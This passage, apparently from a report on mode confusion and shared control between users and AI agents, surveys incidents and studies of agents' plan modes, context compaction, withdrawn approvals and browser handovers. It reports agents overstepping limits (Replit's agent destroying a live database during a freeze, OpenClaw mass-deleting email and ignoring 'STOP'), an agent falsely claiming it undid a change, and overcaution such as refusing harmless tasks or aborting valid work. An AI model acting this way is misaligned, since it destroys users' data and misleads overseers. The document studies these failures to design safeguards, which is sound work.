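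*PLAN mode UI button auto-switches to AGENT, chaos ensues* describes a more complicated case in a version of Cursor from December 2025. The user was planning changes to a deployment script and wrote, "just put the sed commands in the deploy-local script". The agent edited the script twice and committed the result to the project's history. The harness kept sending the model reminders that plan mode was active, but the mode button reportedly changed from "plan" to "agent" without the user touching it.

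This incident fits three of the four causes. The sentence sounds like an order to edit, so the agent may have taken it as approval. If plan mode was still on, as the reminders stated, the agent broke its limits. If the mode had changed, as the button showed, it did so without the user asking. The user and the model may have had different understandings of the mode, and the screen may have shown something different again. The report doesn't contain enough information to tell which was correct. Much of the report also reads as though the agent drafted it, including the word "allegedly" to describe the button's change. Cursor's staff called the problem a known issue with plan mode.

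### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, Replit's agent destroyed the data in Jason Lemkin's live application database, even though Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had declared a code freeze. He wrote on X that the product gave him no way to enforce a freeze. If so, there was no freeze mode for him to misread. In software teams, a code freeze is usually a rule that colleagues follow and that the team's tools may also enforce. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, so the agent kept its access to the live database and could destroy the data in one action.

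The Replit agent did not keep to its limits, but the damage was severe because the agent could reach the production database. The same violation in a copy of the database would have done little harm. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X that the deletion should never have been possible. He announced that Replit was separating development databases from production ones and working on a planning-only mode.

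Replit's current plan mode would prevent some versions of this accident if it works as described. Replit promises that the agent won't change the user's files in this mode, but its comparison of the two modes doesn't mention databases. Snowflake specifies that its plan mode lets the agent look up data but not change the data or the structure of the database. A user who wants a freeze needs to know whether the limit covers files, data and database structure, and the word "plan" doesn't make that clear.

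In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. If a user writes "don't push", this model is supposed to stop the agent from sending its changes to the shared copy of the project. Having a separate model check is safer than leaving the decision to the agent. But Claude Code does not store the instruction as a rule. The second model rereads it from the conversation at each check, and Anthropic recommends adding a rule that forbids the action when the user needs a firm guarantee.

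### What the MANDATE study counted

Individual reports like these cannot show which failures are common. For an October 2026 study, *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues gathered 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect.

The researchers first read posts until they had found 120 that described such a failure, and sorted these into categories. They then used a language model to search larger samples for categories they had missed. The resulting list, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups. Finally, a language model applied the list to every post and identified 4,367 that reported a failure, containing 6,623 separate instances.

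One category, role boundary violation, covers agents that act outside the role or mode the user gave them. The researchers define it with the example of an agent that makes changes in plan mode. They counted 52 instances, or 0.8% of the total.

Some of these 52 instances concern a role that the user described in words rather than a plan mode, such as a case in which someone wanted advice and the agent began rewriting the work. Other planning failures were probably counted in other categories. An agent that departs from an approved plan counts as execution deviation (763 instances), and one that disregards an explicit instruction counts as instruction violation (863 instances). The study has no category for a user's false belief about a mode because it classified what agents did.

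The counts also don't measure how often failures happen. Calculating a rate would require the number of tasks people gave to agents, but the study counted only posts. People are more likely to post after something unusual or damaging, and they can't post about a failure they never noticed. The counts also depend on which communities were included, and one devoted to Claude supplied 1,989 of the 4,367 failure posts. The researchers set their classifier to avoid false alarms, and when they checked it against human judgements of 95 posts, it found only about two-thirds of the failures.

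To test how complaints relate to experience, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent agent users in July and August 2026. Each person read short scenarios for five of the categories and reported whether the same thing had happened to them. The categories' ranking in the survey had almost no relation to their ranking on Reddit (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, but it made up only 1.3% of the Reddit instances.

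The survey is a better guide to prevalence, but still a rough one, because only 14 to 17 people rated each category, most of them worked in software or research, and they answered from memory.

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). Several of these failures involved an agent exceeding its authority, such as by getting around a security control or taking a drastic step without asking.

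This result fits the concern about planning modes, since an unauthorised edit may go unnoticed until someone inspects the files. But the ratings are expectations, and nobody measured whether users caught the failures. Of the 365 ratings, 178 came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible. Unfamiliar failures may therefore seem worse and harder to spot, which could explain part of the correlation.

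Mittal and colleagues list "mode error", from Sarter and Woods, among the established terms closest to their categories. The comparison is useful, but in a role boundary violation the agent, rather than its supervisor, acts as though another mode were on.

### Which remedies fit which failures

The study did not test any remedies, and the companies' documentation does not report how their features affect users' mistakes. The comparison below is therefore based on how each remedy works.

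| Cause of the failure | Enforced limit | Visible status | Explicit approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is wrong about the mode | Helps if the limit matches the user's belief | Helps if it shows what the agent can change | Helps if the agent has to ask before the change |
| The agent does not keep to the mode | Prevents the change | Does not help | Does not help if the agent can act without it |
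| An ambiguous phrase passes for approval | Helps if a phrase cannot lift the limit | Reveals the change afterwards | Prevents it |
| The mode changes unasked | Ends when the mode changes | Helps if the user is looking | Prevents it if the change itself needs approval |

Of the three, only an enforced limit works when the model ignores its instructions, and how much it protects depends on what it covers. xAI's harness blocks only certain tools, so the agent can still reach a file through a tool that isn't blocked. Codex's sandbox limits where the agent's commands can write, whichever tool the agent uses. This is much closer to what users mean by "read-only".

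A strict limit also blocks useful work. In CoCo Desktop's plan mode, the agent cannot install software or build the project, so it can't check whether its plan would work. Users who find this frustrating may turn the limit off, and companies may loosen it, as the exceptions in Claude Code and xAI's agent suggest.

Users don't always choose to enforce limits on an agent. Mittal and colleagues asked participants what they would change after a failure, and participants most often chose the instructions, which accounted for 36% of the longer-term changes. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions than people who had experienced one. Rewriting an instruction is quick and may well reduce the problem, but the agent can still make the unwanted change.

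A visible status label helps a user who has forgotten the mode. Claude Code always displays one. In Codex, the user can type "/status" to see the approval policy and the folders that the agent can write to, but has to remember to check. Pilots often missed mode changes that were shown on their displays, so a label probably does little to alert users to a change they do not expect.

A mode label could help more if it described the agent's behaviour, like the annunciator that Feary and colleagues tested. For example, "edits blocked, shell commands allowed" would correct the main misunderstanding in xAI's design. Even a correct label doesn't help if the model acts against the setting.

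Explicit approval avoids the ambiguity of phrases like "let's use it". Cursor and Snowflake both provide a "Build" button for this purpose. But the button protects the user only if nothing else can end planning, and Baumgarten's agent started work without it. Snowflake also shows a dialog before the agent starts planning, which lets the user decline.

Companies can also require typed approvals to be more specific. When Claude Code's auto mode has blocked an action, the user can approve it in conversation, but the message has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite a project's shared history, because it doesn't name the branch. Under a similar rule for leaving plan mode, Baumgarten's agent would have had to ask what "it" meant.

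More questions would annoy some users. The Reddit posts contained 81 complaints about agents that asked for confirmation when they should have gone ahead. Survey participants, however, rated this among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.2 for getting around a security control. These ratings suggest that one extra question at the end of planning would be a minor annoyance, although users who have to answer many may start to approve without reading.

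## What happens when an agent's working state changes without notice?

An autopilot can change mode while the pilot is looking elsewhere, but the mode annunciation shows the new mode. During a task, the harness may shorten the text an AI agent is working from or hand the task to another model, and someone may change the permissions or facts the task depends on. Unlike a switch out of plan mode, these changes to the agent's working state may not affect any label on the screen.

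### When a summary drops an instruction

The harness sends the model a conversation that grows with every step. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task can fill it. The harness then replaces the older text with a summary so the agent can continue. This is called context compaction, and it can start without the user asking for it.

When compaction summarizes a task, the summary tends to record what the agent has done and what remains. An instruction not to do something leaves little trace in that work, so the summary can easily omit it, and the agent then continues without it. A prompted mode consists only of an instruction, so compaction can end it even though the user never cancelled it. Claude Code's plan mode had some protection when Ronacher examined it, because the harness repeated its reminders during the session. A rule that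 the user types once has no such protection unless the harness stores it elsewhere.

### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an agent that people can run on their own computer and control through chat apps. In February 2026 it began deleting the email of Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that she had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

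Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete email in bulk. A comment in one command described it as the "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that was not on the agent's list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and finally "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued, and another comment in its commands read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on.

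Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that, after a mass deletion, she stopped the agent by killing all the processes on the computer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later apologised and promised that it would not happen again. If that promise existed only in the conversation, a later compaction could remove it too.

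Yue could see the commands as they ran, but Willison's description of the screenshot mentions no notice of the compaction. Like a crew that notices the aircraft flying past its target altitude, she learned of the change from its effects. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, most internal messages appear in a chat only if the user turns on more detailed output. Even users who asked for a compaction could get no reply, because version 2026.6.1 silently dropped the reply to the "/compact" command on all channels, according to a bug report listed in the Openclaw Newsletter.

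Yue reported that compaction was the cause, which fits the fact that the same instruction had worked on a small inbox. But in a long conversation, a model can also drift from an instruction that is still in the text, as Cursor's support has said of planning. The small inbox result fits both explanations, so someone would have to check whether the summary OpenClaw produced contained the instruction.

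PC Gamer called the episode a "rookie error". Yue did rely on an instruction when she could have prevented the damage by giving the agent permission to read but not delete. But she had sensibly tried the agent on a less important inbox first. That test could not reveal the problem because it was too small to trigger compaction.

This case doesn't show how often compaction removes an instruction. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, screened 16,586 issues reported for AI coding tools, confirmed 547 safety failures by hand, and found violated constraints among the main risks. But compaction isn't the only possible cause of a violated constraint. In one of their cases, a developer told the agent to add new code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, then falsely claimed to have undone the change. An agent can do this even when the instruction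 is still in its context. A direct test would give agents a constraint, force a compaction, and record separately whether the summary kept the constraint and whether the agent obeyed it.

### Why her messages did not stop the agent

OpenClaw's harness stops a run when the user sends certain phrases. The phrase must be the whole message, so "stop" works but "stop deleting my emails" does not. The list now includes all three messages Yue sent to try to halt the agent.

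Some of the phrases she sent were evidently not on the list at the time. The release notes of OpenClaw (2026) for test version 2026.2.24, which apparently came out a day or two after her post, list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new stop phrases. That version also accepts punctuation at the end, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" The notes do not mention Yue, but the match is close enough to suggest that her case prompted the change. An earlier version of the project's FAQ, *docs(faq): add stop/cancel task + Codex subscription auth sections*, told users to send "/stop", which she does not seem to have tried.

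The harness treats any message that is not a stop phrase as ordinary conversation. OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that the harness queues incoming messages to keep runs from colliding. By default, the agent now receives a new message the next time the harness calls the model, and the model decides how to respond. Other settings hold messages until the run ends, or abort the run whenever a message arrives. Yue's setting is unclear, but if she had chosen the abort setting, any of her messages should have stopped the agent.

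Her messages may therefore have reached the model, or waited in a queue, without reaching the part of the system that could halt it. Like the Interflug captain, she did what seemed natural in an emergency, but the system did not treat it as a command to disengage.

Wang and colleagues separate incidents in which nobody intervened in time from those in which the intervention failed, because the user has different options in each case. Yue noticed the problem within minutes, so better monitoring would have helped her little. She needed a stop control that works however the user phrases the request, since adding more recognized stop phrases helps only people who happen to choose one of them.

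The effect of a stop key can also depend on the system's state. In GitHub's command-line agent, pressing Ctrl+C cancels the current operation immediately if no prompts are queued. If prompts are queued, each press removes one, and the operation continues until the queue is empty. A user who has queued several corrections may therefore have to press the key several times to stop the operation.

### When authority changes during a task

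An agent's permissions can change without the user editing them, because a setting the user has never filled in follows the software's default, which an update can change. OpenClaw, for example, now lets an agent in one chat service send messages through another unless the user has forbidden it. Upgraded installations that omit this setting get the new default, while those that state a value keep it. In an upgrade note, OpenClaw also warned people who run several agents on a shared server that, if they omit certain settings, agents with the relevant tools can now read other agents' conversations, including those of other users. Anyone who does not read the note before upgrading and checks only their own settings file will see no change.

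The agent's information can also be out of date, rather than the user's. Suppose an agent reads that the owner of a service has approved an update and begins to prepare it. The owner then withdraws the approval, but the files and the destination stay the same. If the service checks only that these are unchanged, it will accept the update, and the owner may be surprised to find it installed. This is an automation surprise without mode confusion, because the owner is right about the current state and the agent is working from an old record.

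Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested how five models behave when this happens. The agents worked on 18 artificial tasks that made lasting changes in test services. Their instructions allowed a change only while the owner's approval, and the conditions under which it was given, still held. Right after the agent's first preparation step or write, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on, such as the version of a document or whether an earlier step had finished.

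Each agent then got either no signal, a factual notice along with the result of the preparation, or a tool for checking the status at any time. Each task had two different changes, which gave 36 runs per model in each condition. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task without authority. For Claude Fable 5, it excludes runs that its provider, Anthropic, refused.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
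|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

The first column makes the agents look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to discover the change, so completing the task was unauthorised whatever the agent thought. The other 14 runs are a fairer test, because the agent could have found the change by reading the record again. Gemma completed the task without authority in 13 of these, Qwen in 11, Sonnet in 9 and GPT in 8, while Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered.

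Pilots check the mode annunciations when they expect a change, and the agents similarly had an approval and no particular reason to doubt it. GPT was the exception and used the status tool in almost every run. A status tool helps only if the agent uses it, whereas the notice arrived automatically. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice happened because it sent the write together with the preparation, before the notice could arrive.

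The experiment does not give a general failure rate. The tasks were artificial, each model ran each case once, and Fable refused some tasks more often than others, so its remaining runs are not a representative sample. Agents may also do worse in ordinary use, where nobody has told them that an approval can lapse.

Sometimes the model has no chance to check. In LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, a person can review a proposed action before it runs. Santos-Grueiro found that the toolkit showed the record as it stood when the model requested a change, accepted approval later, and made the change without rechecking the record. In 23 runs where the record changed in between, LangChain carried out all 28 waiting changes without authority. The person approving such a change, like the agent, may be relying on outdated information.

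Standard test scores can hide the problem. Santos-Grueiro added the withdrawal of an approval to three tasks from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. GPT, Gemma, Sonnet and Fable each made the unauthorised change in all three tasks, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checked only the final database. None of the models made the change when they saw a notice of the withdrawal.

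The same weakness has appeared in products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for faults, all since fixed, in Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Thirteen were for OpenClaw. In five of the 17, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. For example, OpenClaw could run a script under an old approval after someone had rewritten the script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover, as when Cursor's dialog hid part of the command the user was approving.

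### When another model takes over

A harness may also replace the model during a task. In OpenClaw, the user chooses a preferred model and can list others as fallbacks. If the preferred model's provider fails or temporarily refuses requests, the harness puts that model on a cooldown and tries the next one on the list. The task continues, but a different model now reads the instructions and decides what to do.

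The February release notes suggest that users could not always easily see which model might be in use. One repair makes OpenClaw's control page show the default list of fallbacks for an agent that has no list of its own. Another fixes the session-naming code, which had relied on the preferred model even when a fallback was active. If OpenClaw's own components could use the wrong model's information, a user who remembered only the original choice was unlikely to know which model was active. A change in working state may also affect permissions, as when Claude Code drops out of auto mode.

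The experiment on withdrawn approvals gives a rough idea of what an unannounced change of model could do. With the same notice, GPT completed one task without authority and Gemma completed ten. A user who had learned to rely on GPT's response to such notices could misjudge the agent after a fallback to Gemma, even though no permission had changed. The comparison shows that the choice of model can matter, but it doesn't measure the effect of a switch. Santos-Grueiro did not change models during a task, and the differences may partly reflect how each model handled the tools.

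Refusals could prompt a change of model too. In the same study, Anthropic's service refused 107 of Fable's 288 runs under a rule about cybersecurity, although the tasks were harmless. Of these refusals, 65 came at the first request and the other 42 interrupted work that had already begun. If a harness passed the conversation to another model after a refusal, the switch would depend on a filter that the user cannot see.

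### Checking authority at the moment of action

Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making a change should check the authority for it in the same indivisible step, because an approval can disappear between an earlier check and the change. The service must find a current approval for exactly that change and confirm that the facts behind the approval still hold, that any earlier steps have finished, and that nobody has cancelled this line of work.

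All of these conditions have to hold for one and the same approval. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and its owner gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still live. A program that checks each condition separately will find a live approval (number 3) and an approval that matches the current version (number 4), and will allow the change. The correct rule is

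*some single approval meets every condition*

rather than *every condition is met by some approval*. Santos-Grueiro showed this error only in cases built for the purpose, and none of the 17 advisories involves it.

In one test, GPT, Sonnet and Fable ran in OpenHands, an open coding agent. They fixed software bugs and tried to publish the results after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. All 12 attempts succeeded when the publishing service did not check for approval, and all 12 failed when it did. In 11 of the 12 blocked runs, the agent then published to a separate test site, which it had approval to use and which its instructions named as the alternative. None of the agents had checked the approval status before first trying to publish, so only the service's check stopped them from publishing without approval.

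On average, the check took less than a millisecond longer than a simpler one, in a process lasting about 50 milliseconds. Refused work is a larger drawback. When an approval covered one version of a whole ticket, a change to a field that the agent had never read caused three or four refusals per model. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change altered the version named in the other approvals.

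An agent also has to find an acceptable way forward after a refusal. In the 42 cases where this was possible, GPT did so 30 times, Fable 29, Gemma 27, Sonnet 16 and Qwen 9. In all of Fable's failures, its provider had refused to continue.

Someone also has to list every fact that an approval depends on, and the check will miss changes to any fact they leave out. If one service keeps the approvals and another makes the change, the approval service has to issue a short-lived permit. The permit can stay valid for a few seconds after someone withdraws the approval, depending on its lifetime. A very short lifetime reduces that risk but causes more permits to expire before the agent can use them.

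### Storing limits and announcing changes

Checking authority would have helped Yue only if her limit had existed somewhere that the email service or the harness could read it. If the agent had held permission only to read her email, it could not have deleted anything, even if the compaction removed her instruction. But to let it delete the messages she did want to remove, she would have had to change the permission and then restore the limit afterward.

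A weaker method is to keep the user's rules in a file and have the harness add them to the conversation again after every compaction. This keeps the rules from being lost in a summary and needs no change to permissions, but it takes up some of the space that compaction is meant to free. The model can still ignore a rule, as the agent did in Al Hasan and Biswas's case. A repeated instruction may be enough for a preference about writing style, but an enforced limit is worth the inconvenience for deleting email.

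The OpenClaw upgrades changed only settings that users had omitted. This suggests that users can protect themselves with less effort by explicitly setting the permissions they care about, even when those match the current defaults.

Announcing a change worked well for three of the five models in the approval experiment, but warnings can also make agents too cautious. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the model received the result of a record's validity check and had to go ahead or abort without rechecking. GPT, Gemma and Sonnet went ahead with almost none of the invalid records, but GPT also aborted all 54 valid ones, Sonnet 32 and Gemma 29. GPT's stated reason was that it needed to recheck first. An agent that can recheck would probably lose less work but take more steps.

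Compaction may be routine in long tasks, and a user who sees the same notice each time will probably stop reading it, as pilots would learn to ignore a vibration at every mode change. A notice reading "Conversation compacted" would also have given Yue no information about her instruction. A notice that listed the rules the agent was still following would have let her see that one was missing, if she had read it before the agent began deleting.

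## Who is in control when a person and an agent share a browser or desktop?

Users can also accidentally change an agent's working state by clicking on the page it is using. An agent that operates a browser or desktop checks the screen, chooses an action such as a click, carries it out and checks again. If the user changes something between two checks, the agent's next action may be based on an outdated view of the screen.

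How much a person and an agent share depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the agent works on its own virtual computer, and the user can step in. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes ChatGPT working with apps on the user's own Mac, or in their Chrome browser through an extension. Some desktop agents send ordinary mouse and keyboard input, so on the user's own computer they may move the user's pointer. Even an agent with a separate browser shares the user's accounts once the user logs it in. If the user then removes an item from a shopping basket on their phone, it disappears from the agent's basket too.

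### How control changes hands

ChatGPT agent has four main controls. A confirmation requires the agent to ask before it takes a particular action, a pause halts the agent but keeps the task, a takeover lets the user operate the agent's browser, and a stop ends the task. OpenAI promises that the agent asks permission before "actions of consequence" and that the user can interrupt it at any point.

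The agent can also ask the user to take over. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the agent pauses when a site needs a login and prompts the user to take control of the browser. A reviewer for Android Authority saw a similar handover after telling the agent to buy pizza ingredients from Walmart. The site required a human to press and hold a button, so the agent asked the reviewer to take control and do it.

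It is less clear what happens when the user doesn't answer. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of AI agents, reports that the user has to approve steps such as checking out a basket, but that the agent can sometimes go ahead when it asks for other feedback and gets none. The index therefore places the agent at three of the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues describe, from sharing the work with the user to needing only their approval. The user's role may change during a single task.

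CowPilot, a research tool that runs as a Chrome extension, has an agent that highlights the button it is about to press, explains why, and goes ahead unless the user objects within five seconds (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The user can pause the agent, do some steps by hand, and press "resume" as often as they like. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, hands over its browser as soon as the user intervenes and displays a message that the user is in control (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025).

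### One shopping session, step by step

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to order pizza ingredients for delivery on Friday. The agent works in its own browser, and the shopper can take over. At almost every step, the shopper or the agent may be wrong about what the other is doing or about the state of the page.

| Step | What the shopper may wrongly believe | What the agent's next action may wrongly take for granted |
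|---|---|---|
| 1. The shopper makes the request | The agent will only return a list | The shopper wants it to buy the items |
| 2. The agent fills a basket while the shopper reads email | The basket is as they last saw it | The shopper is watching and would object |
| 3. The shop asks for a login, and the agent pauses | The agent is still working | The shopper has seen the request |
| 4. The shopper takes over, logs in and moves the delivery to Saturday | The agent has a record of the change | Delivery is still on Friday |
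| 5. The shopper finishes but does not return control | The agent has resumed | The shopper is still busy |
| 6. The shopper returns control, then removes one more item | The agent will allow for the removal | The basket is as it was at the handback |
| 7. The agent asks for approval to order | The order matches what they set up | The shopper has checked every detail |
| 8. The shopper presses stop just after approving | Stopping cancels the order | Nothing, because the task has ended |

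At steps 3 and 5, the shopper and the agent each wait for the other to act. This wastes time, or loses the delivery slot if the basket expires, but it rarely does other damage. Step 6 is riskier because both act at once. The crew of the destroyer John S. McCain were also wrong about which console controlled the steering, but the shopper's screen may show no sign of a conflict.

In some designs, a similar conflict arises if the shopper grabs the mouse without pressing the takeover button. The agent keeps clicking, much as the Interflug captain's autopilot stayed engaged when he pushed the control column. Magentic-UI avoids this by giving the user control as soon as they intervene. A stop button avoids the problem Yue had with typed messages to OpenClaw, but pressing it at step 8 can't cancel an order the shop has already received.

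### What the agent knows after a handback

The mistake at step 4 is the hardest to see, and each of these products deals with it differently. ChatGPT agent takes no screenshots while the user has control, which helps protect passwords but also leaves the agent with no pictures of anything else the user did. A new screenshot after the handback can show the current page, but probably not a delivery date that the shopper changed two pages earlier.

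During a pause, the CowPilot extension records the user's clicks, typing, scrolling and newly loaded addresses. A language model removes irrelevant actions and rewrites the rest in the form the agent uses for its own steps, and the agent receives this history when the user presses "resume". The record has gaps because it starts only when the user pauses or rejects a step, the language model may discard something that mattered, and the listed actions do not include switching to another open tab. The record includes typed text, so it might also capture a password.

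Magentic-UI asks the user to tell the agent about any changes they made. This avoids recording the user's actions, but the user has to remember what they did. A shopper who took over to log in may not think to mention that they also changed the delivery date.

An agent could instead reread the whole order just before paying, much as Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authority at the moment of action. It would then find "Saturday" where its instructions had "Friday", but without a record of who made the change, it might treat the new date as a mistake and change it back. The agent therefore needs to reread the page and check a history of the user's actions, or else ask the user. Neither research team compared these methods, so it is unclear how often each fails.

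### The eggs that nobody ordered

A journalist asked the AI agent Operator to find cheap eggs, expecting it only to search, but it bought some. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that could only report would have answered the same request with a list.

A takeover button could have helped only if he was watching. Feng and colleagues place Operator at their second level of autonomy, where the user can take control at any time. But users have no reason to step in when they think the agent is only looking things up. They need a limit that works even when they aren't watching, such as a required confirmation before any purchase.

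The Magentic-UI team built such a check, called an action guard. The developer puts each type of action into one of three groups. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, scrolling never does, and a click may or may not. For uncertain actions like clicks, a second language model decides whether to ask the user. Buying eggs usually takes a click, so whether the guard would stop the purchase depends on that model.

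Another safeguard is a separate mode that users turn on when they want the agent to act. Atlas, a browser that OpenAI has since retired, had a sidebar where users could ask questions about a page. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* told them to switch to Agent mode when they wanted ChatGPT to click and navigate. Users who stayed out of Agent mode could ask a question and expect only an answer. The design can also lead to the oldest kind of mode error, in which a user forgets that Agent mode is on, types a question and sets off an action.

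Agents often guess when a request is unclear. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 30 ambiguous desktop tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidied a folder, but the folder contained two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without reading it, and the script deleted all the files. Across the nine models, a language model judged that agents set out to act on an unsupported assumption or risky guess in 74% of runs and carried it through in 43%. The researchers had refined the tasks until they reliably provoked such behaviour, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures don't measure how often current agents do this with ordinary requests.

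### What the 695 incidents count

Wang and colleagues classify the egg purchase as a boundary violation, in which the agent does more than the user thought they had delegated. It is one of 12 "failure modes" in their taxonomy, where "mode" means a kind of failure, not a state of the system.

They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which gathers incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. They searched for agent products by name, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates and checking each case against its sources, they had 695 incidents.

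An incident counted as low autonomy if a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and as high autonomy if the agent took the lead between points of human involvement. There were 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy incidents.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Of these, at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | 261 | 91 |
| Unclear source of information | 224 | 40 |
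| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
| Unclear role of the agent | 88 | 25 |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 54 |
| Behaviour drifts over time | 56 | 13 |
| Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 5 |
| Authority extends beyond its purpose | 44 | 28 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 |

Three of the categories bear most directly on shared control. Limited visibility (38 incidents) means users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. One user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. Insufficient control (81) means users could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent. In a failed intervention or handoff (42), someone noticed the problem and tried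 to stop the agent or transfer control, but failed to regain it. An Australian telecoms company's software kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff were trying to stop it. An incident can belong to several categories, so these counts overlap.

These published cases, like the Reddit complaints that Mittal and colleagues counted, can't show how often agents fail because the total number of tasks is unknown. They also omit successful takeovers, since a shopper who notices the wrong delivery date and corrects it leaves no record.

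The search missed some published cases too. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records the search had not selected, 23 met their criteria. At that rate, the 2,775 records would contain roughly 230 missed cases. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which supports the list of categories, but the number of cases in each category remains uncertain.

Browser agents also don't account for most of these incidents. The 42 failed interventions include cases in which users of the companion chatbot Replika rejected its sexual advances and the advances continued. The two collections do not record how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, or whether the agent had a checkpoint at which it should have asked. Limited visibility may be the smallest category partly because news reports seldom describe what was on the user's screen.

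The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist. A developer can go through the shopping session and ask at each step what the user can see, limit, stop and undo. The question about undoing is worth asking early, because in the 54 high-autonomy cases of "no timely intervention" the agent had often finished before anyone could act.

### What users do when they can step in

CowPilot tested shared control on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark for web agents. It compared an agent alone, a person alone, and the two together, using a stronger and a weaker language model.

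| Who did the task | Success | Steps by the person, on average | All steps, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.5 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 0 | 7.0 |
| Person with Llama 8B | 81% | 4.2 | 8.9 |

With GPT-4o, a person who did about one step in seven roughly doubled the agent's success rate, to 95%. With the weaker model, the person did worse than with no agent. Three of the paper's authors acted as the users and knew exactly how the pause and resume buttons worked, so the 95% shows what practised users can achieve. The six-point advantage over a person working alone is small for 27 tasks.

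Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, then gave CowPilot to 20 other people. Each did ten set tasks, such as finding a used car, and ten of their own choosing, for a total of 400 sessions. Participants stepped in to correct mistakes or break a loop, to add a preference they had not mentioned, and to handle parts of a page that the agent could not, such as drop-down menus. Some did not think to specify a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one.

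The paper reports 1,476 steps taken by people, but its averages per task imply only about 500. Its description of the kinds of intervention is therefore more reliable than its figures for the amount.

The researchers also measured how often users returned control after stepping in, and used this and three other measures to sort the participants into four groups. "Hands-off" users never intervened. "Takeover" users seldom intervened, usually did so late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and sometimes handed back control. "Collaborative" users stepped in briefly and consistently returned control. The study can't show that these are the four natural types of user, because it had only twenty participants and the researchers chose the number of groups. But people evidently differ in what they mean by taking over. An agent that resumed automatically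 after a minute of inactivity would suit a collaborative user but surprise a takeover user who had paused to think.

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour, with three tasks running at once. The participants gave it a usability score of 74.58 out of 100, although only 41.7% agreed they would use it frequently. Several took over when the agent was slow or wrong, and some took over to make a decision themselves or look at something unrelated to the task. One agent carried on with its own idea after the participant added an option, which is the problem at step 6.

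Participants disagreed about confirmations. Six thought adding an item to a basket did not need approval, and four specifically wanted approval for payments. Three found it excessive to have to approve a change of plan they had asked for themselves. The study used observations and interviews without a comparison group, so it shows which problems can occur but not whether Magentic-UI reduces them.

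### Can an agent tell when its user wants to step in?

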